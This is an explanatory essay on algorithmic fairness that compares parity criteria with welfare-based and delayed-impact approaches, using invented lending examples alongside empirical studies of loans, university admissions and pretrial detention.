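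Liu and colleagues show how to include an estimate of the harm a refusal does to an applicant. The bank or regulator subtracts the expected effect of a refusal from that of a loan, then shifts the whole curve down by the average harm from refusal. If a refusal lowers a borrower's score by 50 points, the break-even probability of repayment falls from 0.667 to 0.444. The disagreement with defenders of equal rates is then partly about measurement, but no estimate will settle it for someone who thinks a creditworthy applicant is owed a loan whatever follows.

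### Stopping after one round

Liu and colleagues look at a single round because a system's designers usually know when they will next evaluate and perhaps redesign it. They add that changes in the wider economy may matter more than the bank's rule over longer periods. Other models suggest that results can change in later rounds. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026), simple investment policies can make gaps disappear. In *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), a lender trained for equal opportunity met the criterion early and then returned to pursuing profit.

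Valdrighi and colleagues also ask how the changed population affects the bank. A loan to an applicant exactly at the bank's break-even point costs the bank nothing on average. If the borrower repays, their score goes up and the next loan to them is profitable. If they default, the bank can refuse them next time and lose nothing more. Lending slightly below the break-even point therefore costs the bank very little now and can give it better customers later.

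They tested this on the credit data with a bank that loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. The initial profit-maximising cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. Lowering it to about 580, while keeping the cut-off for white applicants unchanged, reduced the bank's losses in the following round. These figures exclude the bank's losses on the extra loans in the first round, so they do not show that the lower cut-off pays for itself overall.

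The benefit also depended on how the bank pursued fairness. In that test, the bank tried to lower the refusal rate of whichever group had the higher one, which never requires it to refuse more people in the other group. When it instead tried to equalise the two refusal rates, as demographic parity requires, it also raised the cut-off for white applicants. The business it lost among the white majority outweighed the gain, and its later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

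Checking a static measure again later is not enough to reveal harm. In another test, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that default cut a score by 150 points and repayment left it unchanged, so a loan could never raise a score. As the bank lent to more Black applicants, those applicants became less likely to repay in future. Yet the bank's accuracy improved, because more Black applicants now had scores low enough for the bank to refuse them, and more of those refusals counted as correct.

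### Effects that someone has to know

To place a rule on the outcome curve, the bank or regulator must know how often people at each score would repay and how much repayment and default would affect them. Creager and colleagues call this a very strong assumption. Repayment is particularly hard to estimate because a bank sees it only for the people it lends to, so it has the least data on the low-scoring people who would get loans under a fairness constraint.

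The conclusions can depend heavily on these numbers. The next table varies only how many points a borrower in the invented population loses after a default.

| Points lost on default | Borrower's break-even point | Unconstrained | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | +5.75 | +9.875 | +3.875 |
| 150 | 0.67 | +5.25 | +4.125 | −7.875 |
| 225 | 0.75 | +4.5 | −4.5 | −25.5 |

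If a default lowers a borrower's score by 100 points, equal opportunity is the best of the three rules for group A, and demographic parity does no active harm. If it lowers the score by 225, both criteria cause active harm. The unconstrained rule's effect hardly changes, because it lends only to people who rarely default. A regulator unsure of the true figure could reasonably prefer the unconstrained rule for this stability, or a rule that lends to only slightly more people.

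Creager and colleagues measured a similar sensitivity by running the lending model for several rounds with a deliberate error. They used the same repayment probabilities for both groups, although the probabilities in the data differ somewhat between groups. The bank's expected profit changed little, but the groups' average score changes were more sensitive to the error. A model could therefore be accurate enough for the bank's purposes and still predict poorly what happens to borrowers.

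Other institutions can also change what a score means. In another simulation, Creager and colleagues had a credit bureau raise every score below 600 to 600, so the bank could no longer tell these applicants apart. When the bank's cut-off for the minority group was below 600, it lent to people who looked creditworthy but were unlikely to repay, and the group's average outcome got worse. A bank under demographic parity was more prone to this than one under equal opportunity, because it made more loans to people whose scores the bureau had raised.

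One alternative is to use recorded effects instead of an assumed formula. The method in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) trains a classifier to be as accurate as possible within limits on delayed harm, using a measure of the delayed impact on each person in the data. This removes the need to guess the 75 and 150 points, but someone still has to follow people long enough to measure the impact.

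Liu and colleagues accept that their approach works only as well as its model of outcomes, but argue that choosing a fairness criterion without such a model is no safer, because the criterion will affect people's lives whether or not anyone has predicted how. They also say their approach requires less than many causal theories of fairness. It needs an estimate of how a loan affects a person with a given score, but not an account of how race or sex influenced the person's other characteristics.

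Schwöbel and Remmers see a further advantage in having to state each assumption. They ask decision-makers to name an ethical goal, choose a formula for it and then model the rule's effects. Critics can then dispute the goal on moral grounds, and test the formula and the predicted effects with data. A bank that adopts demographic parity without this process makes the same assumptions but doesn't state them.

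### What a group average leaves out

A group's average change doesn't show how many members gain or how many suffer serious losses. Equal opportunity raises A's average by about four points, but 11.5 of every 100 members default, compared with one under the unconstrained rule. Demographic parity lowers A's average by almost eight points, even though most borrowers gain (36.5 of every 100 members, compared with 23.5 who lose). Someone who mainly wanted to avoid serious losses would prefer the unconstrained rule, while someone who wanted as many people as possible to build a good credit record might choose demographic parity.

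The average also gives every point equal weight. A drop from 600 to 450 may shut a person out of ordinary credit, while a drop from 850 to 700 may matter little. Liu and colleagues note that many of their results still hold if the curve measures wellbeing instead of credit scores, and they recommend studying individual outcomes and their spread as well as the mean. But wellbeing is harder to measure than a score, and averaging it would still let one member's gain cancel another's loss. Hellman's objection to justifying the treatment of individuals by benefits to their group also applies here.

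The measure can also conflict with a concern for equality between groups. The unconstrained rule raises A's average by 5.25 points and B's by 31.5, so the gap grows by about 26 points. Equal opportunity raises A's average by 4.1 points and B's by 25, so the gap grows by only about 21, but both groups end up with lower averages than under the unconstrained rule. Demographic parity does worse on both counts, since it lowers A's average and widens the gap by about 39 points.

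## The case for maximising welfare directly instead of equalising rates

A bank that knows how its loans affect borrowers can choose the lending rule that does people the most good, rather than only checking a rule for harm. On this view, what matters is how people's lives go, and equal rates are a poor proxy for that.

Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, want welfare to become a core aim of the whole field. They define it with a standard formula from economics:

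welfare = average of w × u

Here u is what a person gains from the decision, and w is the weight a policymaker gives to that gain. A fairness constraint can equalise gains but contains no term for their size. Accuracy is the special case of the formula in which every correct prediction is worth the same to everyone.

Rosenfeld and Xu give the example of a school that offers extra help before an exit exam and trains a model to predict which students the help will enable to pass. The model maximises the number of passes but does not account for how much a pass is worth to each student or whether the chosen students will turn up. Their position paper has no experiments, so evidence that parity can fail to improve welfare has to come from other work.

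### How a tighter constraint can hurt everyone

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, studied support vector machines, which draw a straight boundary through the data and select everyone on one side. They limited the covariance between group membership and distance from the boundary, a common substitute for parity because it is easier to compute. They gradually tightened this limit and tracked the effect on each person.

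As the fairness constraint tightened, the decision boundary sometimes moved and the learner's loss grew, but nobody crossed the boundary, so no decision changed. If someone did cross and went from selected to refused, their group lost a favourable decision, the other group gained nothing, and the learner was worse off too. Always preferring the "fairer" classifier therefore violates the Pareto principle, a basic axiom of welfare economics under which a planner should not choose an option when everyone affected prefers another. On census data, the shares of men and women selected rose and fell irregularly as the constraint tightened.

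The hypothetical bank can produce the same result with exact selection rates. Suppose the law forbids it from using group membership. It can choose applicants by lottery, but everyone in a score band must have the same chance. The cheapest way to narrow the gap in selection rates is then to turn away good customers in both groups.

| Largest gap allowed | Selection rate, A / B | Bank's profit per 100 applicants |
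|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 10% / 60% | 25.5 |
| 25 points | 5% / 30% | 12.75 |
| None | 0% / 0% | 0 |

Every loan in the table goes to someone with a 0.9 chance of repaying, so the loans that both groups lose would have helped them. With group-specific thresholds, demographic parity would not have cut lending to A, so the danger is greatest where the law forbids them. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, in *Designing equitable algorithms*, likewise argue that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for marginalised people and can leave all groups worse off.

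Hu and Chen count every favourable decision as a benefit. This assumption is more reasonable for a job or a college place than for a loan to someone who will probably default.

### Inequality inside the groups

Satisfying a criterion that compares groups can also harm the weaker members of one group. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, illustrate this with an employer and two groups of equal size. Workers in group 1 have a productivity of 0, 1, 2 or 3, in equal numbers, and workers in group 2 have a productivity of 1 or 2. Each hire costs 0.7, so the employer hires everyone except the workers with a productivity of 0. The average productivity of those hired is 2 in group 1 and 1.5 in group 2.

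Now a regulator requires those averages to match, which is a form of predictive parity. The employer complies by no longer hiring the less productive half of group 2. Nobody gains a job, and the people who lose theirs already had low incomes. If a worker's income is their productivity plus 1 for having the job, the variance of income rises from about 1.2 to 1.6.

The result in this example depends on the cost of hiring. The employer could also have matched the averages by hiring the zeros in group 1, which is only slightly more expensive at a cost of 0.7. At any cost below two thirds, this would be the cheaper choice, and the variance would fall to 0.75. The same constraint can therefore raise or lower inequality depending on the cost of hiring, which its definition does not include.

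Kasy and Abebe also estimated how changes to COMPAS scores would affect jail time in Broward County. They compared the actual scores with two alternatives. One lowers every Black defendant's score by one point and raises every white defendant's by the same amount. The other simulates perfect prediction by giving the top score to everyone who reoffended and the bottom score to everyone else.

| Scores | Share of high scorers who reoffended, Black / white | Average jail time in days, Black / white | Range covering the middle half of defendants, in days |
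|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49 / 37 | 24 |
| Actual | 64% / 60% | 53 / 29 | 25 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 66 / 43 | 60 |

Predictive parity improves from each row to the next, while jail time becomes more unequal. Removing the adjustment roughly doubles the racial gap. Moving from there to perfect prediction barely changes that gap but makes jail time vary much more across defendants. The estimates depend on the strong assumption that defendants with the same recorded characteristics received different scores essentially at random. Jail time also doesn't measure the welfare of potential victims, who might prefer the last row.

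### Maximising one group's gain within a profit limit

Liu and colleagues' alternative to parity puts the outcome curve into the objective:

maximise A's average change in score, subject to lost profit ≤ δ

The bank chooses δ, the most profit it will give up. It starts from its unconstrained rule, keeps the cut-off for B where it is, and lowers the cut-off for A until the curve peaks or the lost profit reaches δ. In the lending example, each extra loan in A's second band costs the bank 0.25 units and raises the borrower's expected score by 18.75 points.

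| Profit the bank will give up | A's selection rate | A's average change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | +5.25 |
| 1% | 15.7% | +6.3 |
| 1.8% or more | 20% | +7.1 |

Equal opportunity costs this bank 36% of its profit and raises A's average credit score by only 4.1 points. The bank can raise A's average more than either parity criterion does while giving up less than 2% of its profit. This comparison assumes that the effects of repayment and default are known, and it measures welfare only by credit scores.

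The method favours A because its objective includes only A's welfare. If a point counted equally for everyone, a loan in the second band would be worth as much in B as in A and would cost the bank the same. If the bank were also allowed to give up enough profit, the best rule would be a single cut-off for both groups at the borrower's break-even point of 0.67, instead of the bank's 0.8. That would cost the bank 18% of its profit. Welfare maximisation therefore leads to separate cut-offs only if gains in one group count for more or if loans affect the groups differently.

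### Whose welfare function?

Somebody has to choose the weights, and reasonable people disagree about them. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both believed that society would agree on one way of combining people's welfare. But according to *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), Harsanyi thought people would choose the sum of everyone's welfare, while Rawls thought they would judge a society by its worst-off member.

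Hu and Chen prove that any classifier's decisions maximise welfare under some set of weights, even if its designer refuses to choose any. Kasy and Abebe use the same idea to measure power. Suppose Ann would gain 10 units from help and Ben would gain 40, and helping either costs the same. An official who helps Ann and refuses Ben is treating a unit of gain to Ann as worth more than four times a unit to Ben. An auditor can infer such weights from a lender's decisions and ask who chose them.

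Objectives that differ philosophically sometimes produce similar levels of welfare. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) compared cash transfers designed to minimise poverty with transfers from the same budgets designed to maximise total welfare. The poverty-minimising transfers produced only 1% less welfare, although the welfare-maximising ones included more large payments. But both objectives strongly favour the poor, so this result is no reason to expect a bank's shareholders and its borrowers to pick similar rules.

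Another approach is to ask the people affected. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) uses an auction to find out how much an accurate prediction is worth to each person, then trains a classifier to maximise the total value. Only people in the training data pay. It uses an auction because, as Rosenfeld and Xu point out, people who want accurate predictions for themselves have a reason to exaggerate how much they value them. But a rich person can bid more than a poor one for the same benefit. Kasy and Abebe's version of the formula multiplies each person's willingness to pay by a welfare weight, which can correct for wealth, but someone must again choose the weights.

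### Applicants who want the loan anyway

A welfare objective can also be paternalistic. Suppose an applicant in the third band needs a loan to repair the car she drives to work. Her chance of repaying is 0.6, so the model counts the loan as an expected loss of 15 points from her credit score. She may reasonably care more about keeping her job.

Economists usually measure the benefit of a decision by the amount of money that would leave the person equally well off without it. If an applicant would give up a loan only in return for $500, the loan is worth $500 to her. By this measure, almost every loan people apply for is a benefit, and the case against lending to more of group A becomes much weaker. The measure assumes that applicants know their own risks. An applicant may not realise that four in ten borrowers like her default, but the bank could tell her and let her decide.

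This objection is weak against Liu and colleagues' rule in the lending example. The bank loses one unit on the average loan in the applicant's band, so it would refuse her even if it ignored her welfare. The rule only adds loans to those the bank would have made. The objection is stronger against a regulator who stops a high-fee lender from making profitable loans that borrowers want.

### A classifier that has to pass a test

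ELF, the algorithm in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, uses past records instead of an assumed formula. Each record contains a person's characteristics, group and outcome, the decision an earlier classifier made, and a later measure of wellbeing, such as savings rate after two years. The user sets a minimum average for that measure in each group and the largest acceptable probability, δ, of returning a classifier that fails to meet those minimums.

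1. ELF divides the records into two parts.
2. It uses one part to train a candidate, looking for the most accurate classifier that seems likely to pass the test.
3. It uses the other part to estimate how people would have fared under the candidate. Each recorded impact gets a weight equal to the candidate's probability of making the recorded decision divided by the old classifier's probability of making it. If the old classifier approved similar people 20% of the time and the candidate would approve them 60% of the time, an approved person's result counts three times.
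4. It subtracts the weighted impacts from the required minimum to get an estimated shortfall, then calculates an upper confidence bound on the average shortfall.
5. If the bound is below zero, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

With the version based on Student's t-test, the bound is:

average shortfall + t × s/√m

Here s is the standard deviation of the estimates, m is their number, and t depends on δ. Suppose the candidate is estimated to exceed the minimum by 5 points, with s = 60 and δ = 5%. With 400 records, the bound is −5 + 4.95 = −0.05, so the candidate just passes. With 100 records and the same estimated benefit, the bound is −5 + 9.96 = 4.96, so ELF returns nothing.

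The weights work only if the old classifier had some chance of making each decision that the candidate classifier might make, so a bank that applied a strict cut-off cannot use its records to test a lower one.

The developers tested ELF on records of young people leaving foster care in the United States, with a classifier that predicted who would find a full-time job. Across 500 trials, ELF never returned a classifier that violated the impact limits for Black or white youth. Every competing method, including the reductions algorithm and others built for static criteria, violated at least one of those limits. With 1,000 records, ELF was 83% accurate and its competitors were more than 90% accurate, but the difference shrank with more data. With about 4,100 records, ELF returned a classifier 91% of the time.

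The researchers tested ELF on delayed impacts that they generated with a formula. In the main experiment, a person's impact was 0.9 times the prediction plus random noise. The requirement to do no worse than the old classifier therefore meant giving each group at least as many favourable predictions as before. The experiment is good evidence that the statistical guarantee works, but it does not show that ELF improves people's welfare.

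### Working backwards from the long run

ELF checks one later measurement. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2023) instead chooses a rule based on the population it would eventually produce. It uses a Markov chain, a model in which a person's next score depends only on their current score and what happens now.

Suppose people have either a low or a high score, and that under some lending rule, 20% of low scorers move up each year and 10% of high scorers move down. The share of high scorers, h, stops changing when 0.1h = 0.2(1 − h), which gives h = 2/3. A group that starts with 10% high scorers and a group that starts with 60% both approach this share, and the gap between them falls from 50 percentage points to about 8 after five years.

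The lending rule affects how often people's scores rise or fall, so each rule has its own long-run population. Rateike and colleagues search for the rule whose long-run population best meets a chosen goal, such as the highest profit with nearly equal true positive rates. They consider only rules under which a person can eventually get from any score to any other and the population does not cycle. These conditions guarantee that the population settles in the same state wherever it starts. If no such rule can meet the goal, planners need a different goal or a rule that changes over time.

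On the 2003 credit-score data, Rateike and colleagues' long-run rule was as fair as a classifier retrained for equal opportunity at every step, and earned only slightly less than one retrained for profit. The classifier retrained for equal opportunity achieved equality by lending to everyone. But the long-run rule can treat groups unequally while the population is still converging, so a lender would have to justify its current unequal rates with a forecast. Rateike and colleagues advise weighing the effect of this unequal treatment on public trust.

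The choice of goal also matters, though its effects can take a long time to appear. Rateike and colleagues modelled a non-profit lender that maximised people's ability to repay without losing money. For about 40 steps, its true positive rates were closer to equal than under the equal opportunity rule, but then they became highly unequal. If a step is a year, the people who approved the rule would no longer be in charge by then. The simulations also assumed that default leaves a score unchanged, so they could not show the harm from extra lending that Liu and colleagues warn about.

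### Helping the worst-off first

*Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (Wu, Abebe and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under the welfare formula with equal weights, helping whoever would gain most in the next period can be a mistake. In the paper's model, a planner can help M of N people in each period. A person at welfare level U gains f(U) on average if helped and loses g(U) if not, so the immediate benefit of helping is f(U) + g(U).

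Wu and colleagues assume that better-off people gain more from help and lose less without it. They compare a "utilitarian" policy, which helps those with the largest immediate benefit, with a "Rawlsian" one, which helps those with the lowest welfare. The utilitarian policy ends up helping the same M people for ever, while everyone else sinks to the level where losses are greatest. The Rawlsian policy lifts everyone to the level where losses are smallest. Average welfare then grows at these rates per period:

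Rawlsian: (M/N) × f_max − ((N − M)/N) × g_min

Utilitarian: (M/N) × f_max − ((N − M)/N) × g_max

Suppose the planner can help two people out of ten in each period. Each person helped gains between 10 and 12 units of welfare, and each person not helped loses between 1 and 2. The utilitarian policy raises two people by 12 units per period while the other eight lose 2 each, so average welfare grows by 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8 units per period. Under the Rawlsian policy, it grows by 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6.

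The result requires what Wu and colleagues call the survival condition, that help outweighs losses even in the worst case. When everyone has the same limits on gains and losses, the condition is M × f_min > (N − M) × g_max. The example meets it, since 20 is greater than 16. If resources are so scarce that no policy can keep everyone from ruin, the ranking reverses, because spreading help thinly saves nobody. In simulations that met the survival condition, the policies tied when everyone lost at the same rate, and the utilitarian policy did better when better-off people lost more and gained more from help.

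Choosing people at random also achieves the Rawlsian growth rate in the long run, though more slowly. The advantage therefore comes from spreading help around, which does not require giving priority to the worst-off. The result is also consistent with maximising welfare, because a utilitarian who looked far enough ahead would reject the short-sighted policy too.

Wu and colleagues also ran the model with starting incomes from a US household survey. The Rawlsian policy did worse at first and overtook the utilitarian one after a few hundred periods. If a period is a month, an evaluation after five years would have favoured the utilitarian policy, which did worse in the long run. The simulation used invented gains and losses. In the model, help also always benefits the recipient on average, so the conclusion applies better to cash aid or job training than to credit. In the lending example, serving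 the worst-off first would mean lending to the people with a 0.4 chance of repaying, who lose 60 points on average.

### Changing the terms of the decision

All these methods decide who gets a loan but don't change the loan itself. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, argues that reformers should also ask what creates the difference between groups and why the decision has such serious consequences. A bank could offer a cheaper loan, for example, and a college could support students after admitting them. Narayanan (2026) similarly argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people, and that what happens to them depends heavily on the organisation using the algorithm.

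Suppose the invented bank agreed to reschedule missed payments, and this cut the damage from a default from 150 points to 75.

| Rule | A's average change, default costs 150 points | A's average change, default costs 75 points |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | +5.25 | +6.0 |
| Equal opportunity | +4.1 | +12.75 |
| Demographic parity | −7.9 | +9.75 |
| Best cut-off for A | +7.1 | +12.75 |

No cut-off can raise A's average by more than 7.1 points on the original terms, but both parity criteria do so on the new terms, and equal opportunity happens to produce the best rate for A. The unconstrained bank's effect on A barely changes, so better terms do the most good when combined with a rule under which the bank lends to more people. The table does not include the cost of rescheduling to the bank.

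*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) calculates the best achievable welfare from cash aid in Ethiopia for different combinations of data coverage, share of households eligible and payment size. A government can use such calculations to see whether its next dollar would do more good if spent on finding poor households, reaching more of them or paying each one more.

The designers of a classifier often cannot change interest rates or student support. Better terms also do not remove scarcity, since a college that supports its students well still has to turn applicants away. But a regulator or a bank's directors can change both the terms and the cut-off. If they consider only the cut-off, they may spend years arguing over the less important choice.

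## Does being selected help or harm the person at the margin?

Whether a bank changes its terms or its cut-off, the result depends on how a loan affects the people who get it. The argument about delayed harm depends most on marginal applicants, whose decisions would flip if the cut-off moved slightly. In Liu and colleagues' model, the effect of a loan on these applicants is the slope of the outcome curve, so its sign determines whether slightly more lending helps or harms the group.

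Lenders pick people who were already more likely to do well, so comparing borrowers with rejected applicants cannot measure the effect of getting a loan. Economists have therefore looked for cases in which something close to chance determined who got a loan, a college place or release from jail.

### Expensive loans in South Africa

Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, ran an experiment with a South African company that lent to the working poor. In late 2004, its loan officers divided the new applicants they had rejected into hopeless cases and near misses. A computer then picked 325 of the 787 near misses at random for the officers to approve. The officers, who had a financial incentive to avoid bad loans, approved 53% of these applicants. Only 2% of the other 462 near misses got a loan.

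The median loan was $127, about 40% of the borrower's monthly income. Nearly all borrowers had four months to repay, at an annual interest rate of 200%. Six to twelve months after the applications, a survey firm that did not know about the experiment interviewed 626 of the households.

| Outcome | Difference between near misses the computer picked and the rest |
|---|---|
| Applicant has a job | +11 percentage points |
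| Household is above the poverty line | +7.4 points |
| Someone in the household went hungry in the past month | −5.8 points |
| Applicant's score on a stress scale | +8% |

The results for poverty and stress are less certain than the other two. Since only about half of the people the computer picked got a loan, the effects on borrowers are roughly twice these figures. Everyone in the experiment had a job when they applied, so the loans probably helped people keep their jobs, for instance by paying for transport to work. According to J-PAL, a research network that summarises such trials, symptoms of depression fell among men even though stress rose.

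The loans did not damage borrowers' credit standing. Two years later, the near misses the computer had picked were about seven percentage points more likely than the others to have a credit score, and their scores were no lower. About 71.5% of the marginal borrowers repaid in full. Liu and colleagues assume that a credit score rises 75 points after repayment and falls 150 after default, which at this repayment rate gives an average gain of about 11 points per loan. Their model would therefore not have predicted harm here either.

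The marginal loans also earned the lender a profit of roughly $32 each. In Liu and colleagues' model, a bank never turns away profitable customers, because it knows everyone's chance of repaying. This lender lacked that information, and its officers were too cautious. When a lender is too cautious, a rule that pushes it to lend more can benefit both the lender and its borrowers.

These results apply only to people near the cut-off. The officers had classed another 705 applicants as hopeless, and the computer picked none of them.

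### Payday loans in Britain

Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt, in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?* (2019), found much worse results for a similar kind of borrower. They studied 735,192 people who applied for their first payday loan in 2012 or 2013 and linked their applications to credit files. Each lender had a score threshold that applicants did not know. People just above a threshold were nearly identical to people just below it, but were 45 percentage points more likely to get a payday loan from any lender within a week.

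Dividing the difference in a later outcome by 0.45 gives the effect of the loan itself. For example, if people just above the threshold are 14 percentage points more likely to miss a payment than people just below it, the loan raises a borrower's chance of missing one by about 31 percentage points.

For the first few months at most, borrowers were slightly less likely to exceed their overdraft limit or default on other debts. Then their finances got worse. Six to twelve months after the loan:

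- Their chance of missing a payment on other debts was 31 points higher.
- Their chance of exceeding their overdraft limit was 13 points higher.
- The share of their total debt that consisted of other loans in default was 7 points higher.

Their credit scores also fell by about 26 points more than they otherwise would have. Gathergood and colleagues caution that credit-bureau scores carry limited information in Britain, where lenders mostly rely on their own scores.

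They also compared borrowers with non-borrowers at every level of credit score, adjusting for age, income and other characteristics. A payday loan was associated with a fall of about 58 points for people in the lowest tenth of scores and a rise of about 16 points for people in the highest tenth. This comparison is weaker because who borrowed was not random or close to random. But the pattern fits Liu and colleagues' assumption that people with higher scores benefit more from a loan.

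Evidence from the United States is mixed. Melzer, in *The Real Costs of Credit Access*, used geographic differences in the availability of payday loans and found that access made it harder for low-income households to pay their mortgage, rent and utility bills. But Adair Morse found that payday loans helped people cope with natural disasters.

### Why the two results differ

The British loans had a much higher annual interest rate but were much shorter. Interest on a typical loan came to a similar amount in both countries.

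| | South Africa | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Typical loan | $127 for four months | £260 for 17 days |
| Annual interest rate | 200% | About 500% |
| Interest on that loan | About $60 | About £60 |
| Main outcomes studied | Jobs, income, hunger, credit scores | Missed payments, defaults, overdrafts |

The British borrowers had to repay their loans within weeks, and many then borrowed again. Accepted customers took an average of six payday loans a year, which would cost about £360 in interest at these rates. Lenders could try repeatedly, at very little cost, to collect from a borrower's bank account, and Gathergood and colleagues suggest that these attempts may explain some of the overdraft problems.

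The effect of a loan also depends on what people would have done without it. In South Africa, many relied on friends, relatives or moneylenders, some of whom charged 30% to 100% a month, compared with 11.75% at the company in the experiment. People the computer picked were 11 percentage points less likely to say they would use one of these informal sources for their next loan, so the new loans may have replaced worse ones. In Britain, refused applicants mostly did not turn to other expensive credit, while accepted applicants took out more personal loans and credit cards on top of the payday loan.

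Loans also affected borrowers' credit records in different ways. Some South African applicants had too little credit history to have a score, and a loan could give them one. The main change in the British borrowers' records was an increase in missed payments.

The British results also predate stricter regulation. Since January 2015, regulators have capped the price of payday loans, limited how often borrowers can extend them and enforced affordability checks more strictly, so the harm to marginal borrowers may now be smaller.

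### Small loans by mobile phone

More recent experiments concern loans that people apply for on a phone. For *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues worked with a Nigerian lender that automatically approved a random half of new applicants, whatever their credit score. After three months, approval had substantially raised the subjective wellbeing of people whom the lender would otherwise have refused. Offering larger loans made no difference to subjective wellbeing, and neither approval nor larger loans had a significant effect on other measures of welfare.

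J-PAL's *Welfare Impacts of Micro-Loans in Nigeria* reports that the 1,618 participants borrowed about $15 at first and $56 in total over the three months. Loans this small were unlikely to change anyone's income much, and three months is too short to show the full consequences of default.

A larger Kenyan study also found economic benefits, with loans raising borrowers' income and employment. The Standard's *Digital loans challenge credit norms, boost income* describes the research, which covered 20,092 customers of the lender Tala. Tala had randomly approved some people despite their poor credit profiles. The benefits were greater for people with little access to other credit, which supports the explanation that a loan's effect depends on the borrower's alternatives.

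Defaulting on even a small digital loan can have lasting consequences, because lenders often refuse further credit to people who have not repaid. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default* points out that many of these people defaulted after a temporary financial shock rather than on purpose. It describes a trial that offered a payment plan, renewed eligibility for credit if they repaid, or both to borrowers who were 90 to 150 days overdue. Measures like these could make a lending rule less harmful without changing its cut-off.

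Loans can also affect people other than the borrower. Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access Using Randomized Supply Decisions to Estimate the Impacts* found mixed effects when a lender in Manila extended credit to more small-business owners. Profits may have risen, apparently because the businesses shed unproductive workers. An outcome curve for borrowers would include the profits but not the lost jobs.

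### Admission to selective universities

A university place might also harm the person who gets it. According to the "mismatch hypothesis", students admitted to a selective university with lower grades and test scores than their classmates would do better at a less selective one, where their classmates are similarly prepared. If so, lowering the cut-off for a disadvantaged group would hurt the extra students who get in.

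Proposition 209 provided a test when it ended race-based affirmative action at California's public universities in 1998. Until then, some University of California campuses used something close to group-specific thresholds. Berkeley, for example, guaranteed admission to applicants who scored above 7,150 on an index of grades and test results, or above 6,500 if they were Black, Hispanic or Native American.

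In *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209*, Bleemer (2021) followed all in-state freshman applicants to the university from 1994 to 2002, wherever they enrolled. He measured how outcomes for Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants changed after the ban, then subtracted the change among white and Asian applicants with similar grades and test scores, to remove trends that affected all applicants alike.

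After the ban, applicants from the three minority groups were 7.6 percentage points less likely to attend one of the three most selective campuses. Among the quarter with the lowest academic scores, the share who earned a bachelor's degree within six years fell by 4.3 points. Average wages between the ages of 24 and 34 fell by about 5%. These averages include many applicants who would have gone to the same college anyway, so the effect on those who had to go elsewhere was probably much larger.

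The wage result is less certain than the degree result. The wage drop came from Hispanic applicants, and Bleemer found no evidence of one for Black applicants, though that estimate is imprecise. Minority applicants' relative wages were also already declining before the ban. Bleemer adjusted for this by ranking each person against older graduates from the same ethnic group, and still found a drop of about one percentile.

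Arcidiacono and colleagues (2014) reached a different conclusion in *Affirmative action and university fit*. They found that minority graduation rates rose 4.35 percentage points after the ban and attributed 18% of this increase, about 0.8 points, to a better match between students and campuses. Bleemer replies that their data recorded grades and test scores only coarsely, so they could not fully account for changes in who applied and enrolled. When he used the exact scores, the increase disappeared. His evidence is stronger because it is more detailed and includes students who left the university system, though he was working for the University of California at the time.

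Admission matters less for people with good alternatives. Bleemer compared white and Asian applicants just above and below Berkeley's threshold in 1996 and 1997. Those just below were much less likely to get in, but they went to universities of similar quality and later had similar degrees and earnings. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out some benefit from admission, but they suggest that affirmative action helped the students it admitted more than it hurt those it displaced.

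Bleemer's results also make it harder to apply the outcome curve to universities. Liu and colleagues assume that people with lower scores benefit less from selection, but in California, the number of degrees earned fell most among the lowest-scoring minority applicants when they lost access to selective campuses. The curve for a university may therefore keep rising as it admits applicants well below its usual cut-off.

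### Detention before trial

In bail decisions, selection means staying in jail. The marginal defendant is someone whom one judge would release and another would detain.

Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) measured the effect of pretrial detention using data on more than 420,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami. Courts there assign cases to bail judges more or less at random, and some judges detain more people than others. Because strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, comparing what later happens to those defendants can reveal the effect of detention.

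The American Economic Association's *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018) reports that pretrial release lowered the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points, mostly because guilty pleas fell by 10.8 points. Critics of the bail system say that detained people plead guilty to get out of jail. A conviction stays on a person's record and may raise their risk score if the police arrest them again, so detaining someone once can make them more likely to be detained again.

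Detention also affects work. In *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention*, Dobbie and Yang (2021) restate the earlier finding that detained defendants were nearly 10 percentage points less likely to have a formal job later. This effect is large because only 32% of detained people had been employed in the year before their arrest. They estimate that three days in jail costs a person about $29,000 in earnings and benefits over a working life, but warn that the estimates behind this figure are noisy.

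Courts must weigh the harm of detention to defendants against other people's safety. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang also found that detention prevented some crime and missed court dates before trial, but had no net effect on future crime. If a court uses a single risk cut-off and has underestimated the harm to defendants, it should raise the cut-off for everyone.

Requiring equal detention rates for black and white defendants would change who goes to jail. The Philadelphia and Miami results suggest that in Broward County, the black defendants this rule freed would benefit, and the additional white defendants it jailed would be more likely to be convicted and to lose work. Comparing detention rates does not measure either effect.

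### Whether a credit score tracks wellbeing

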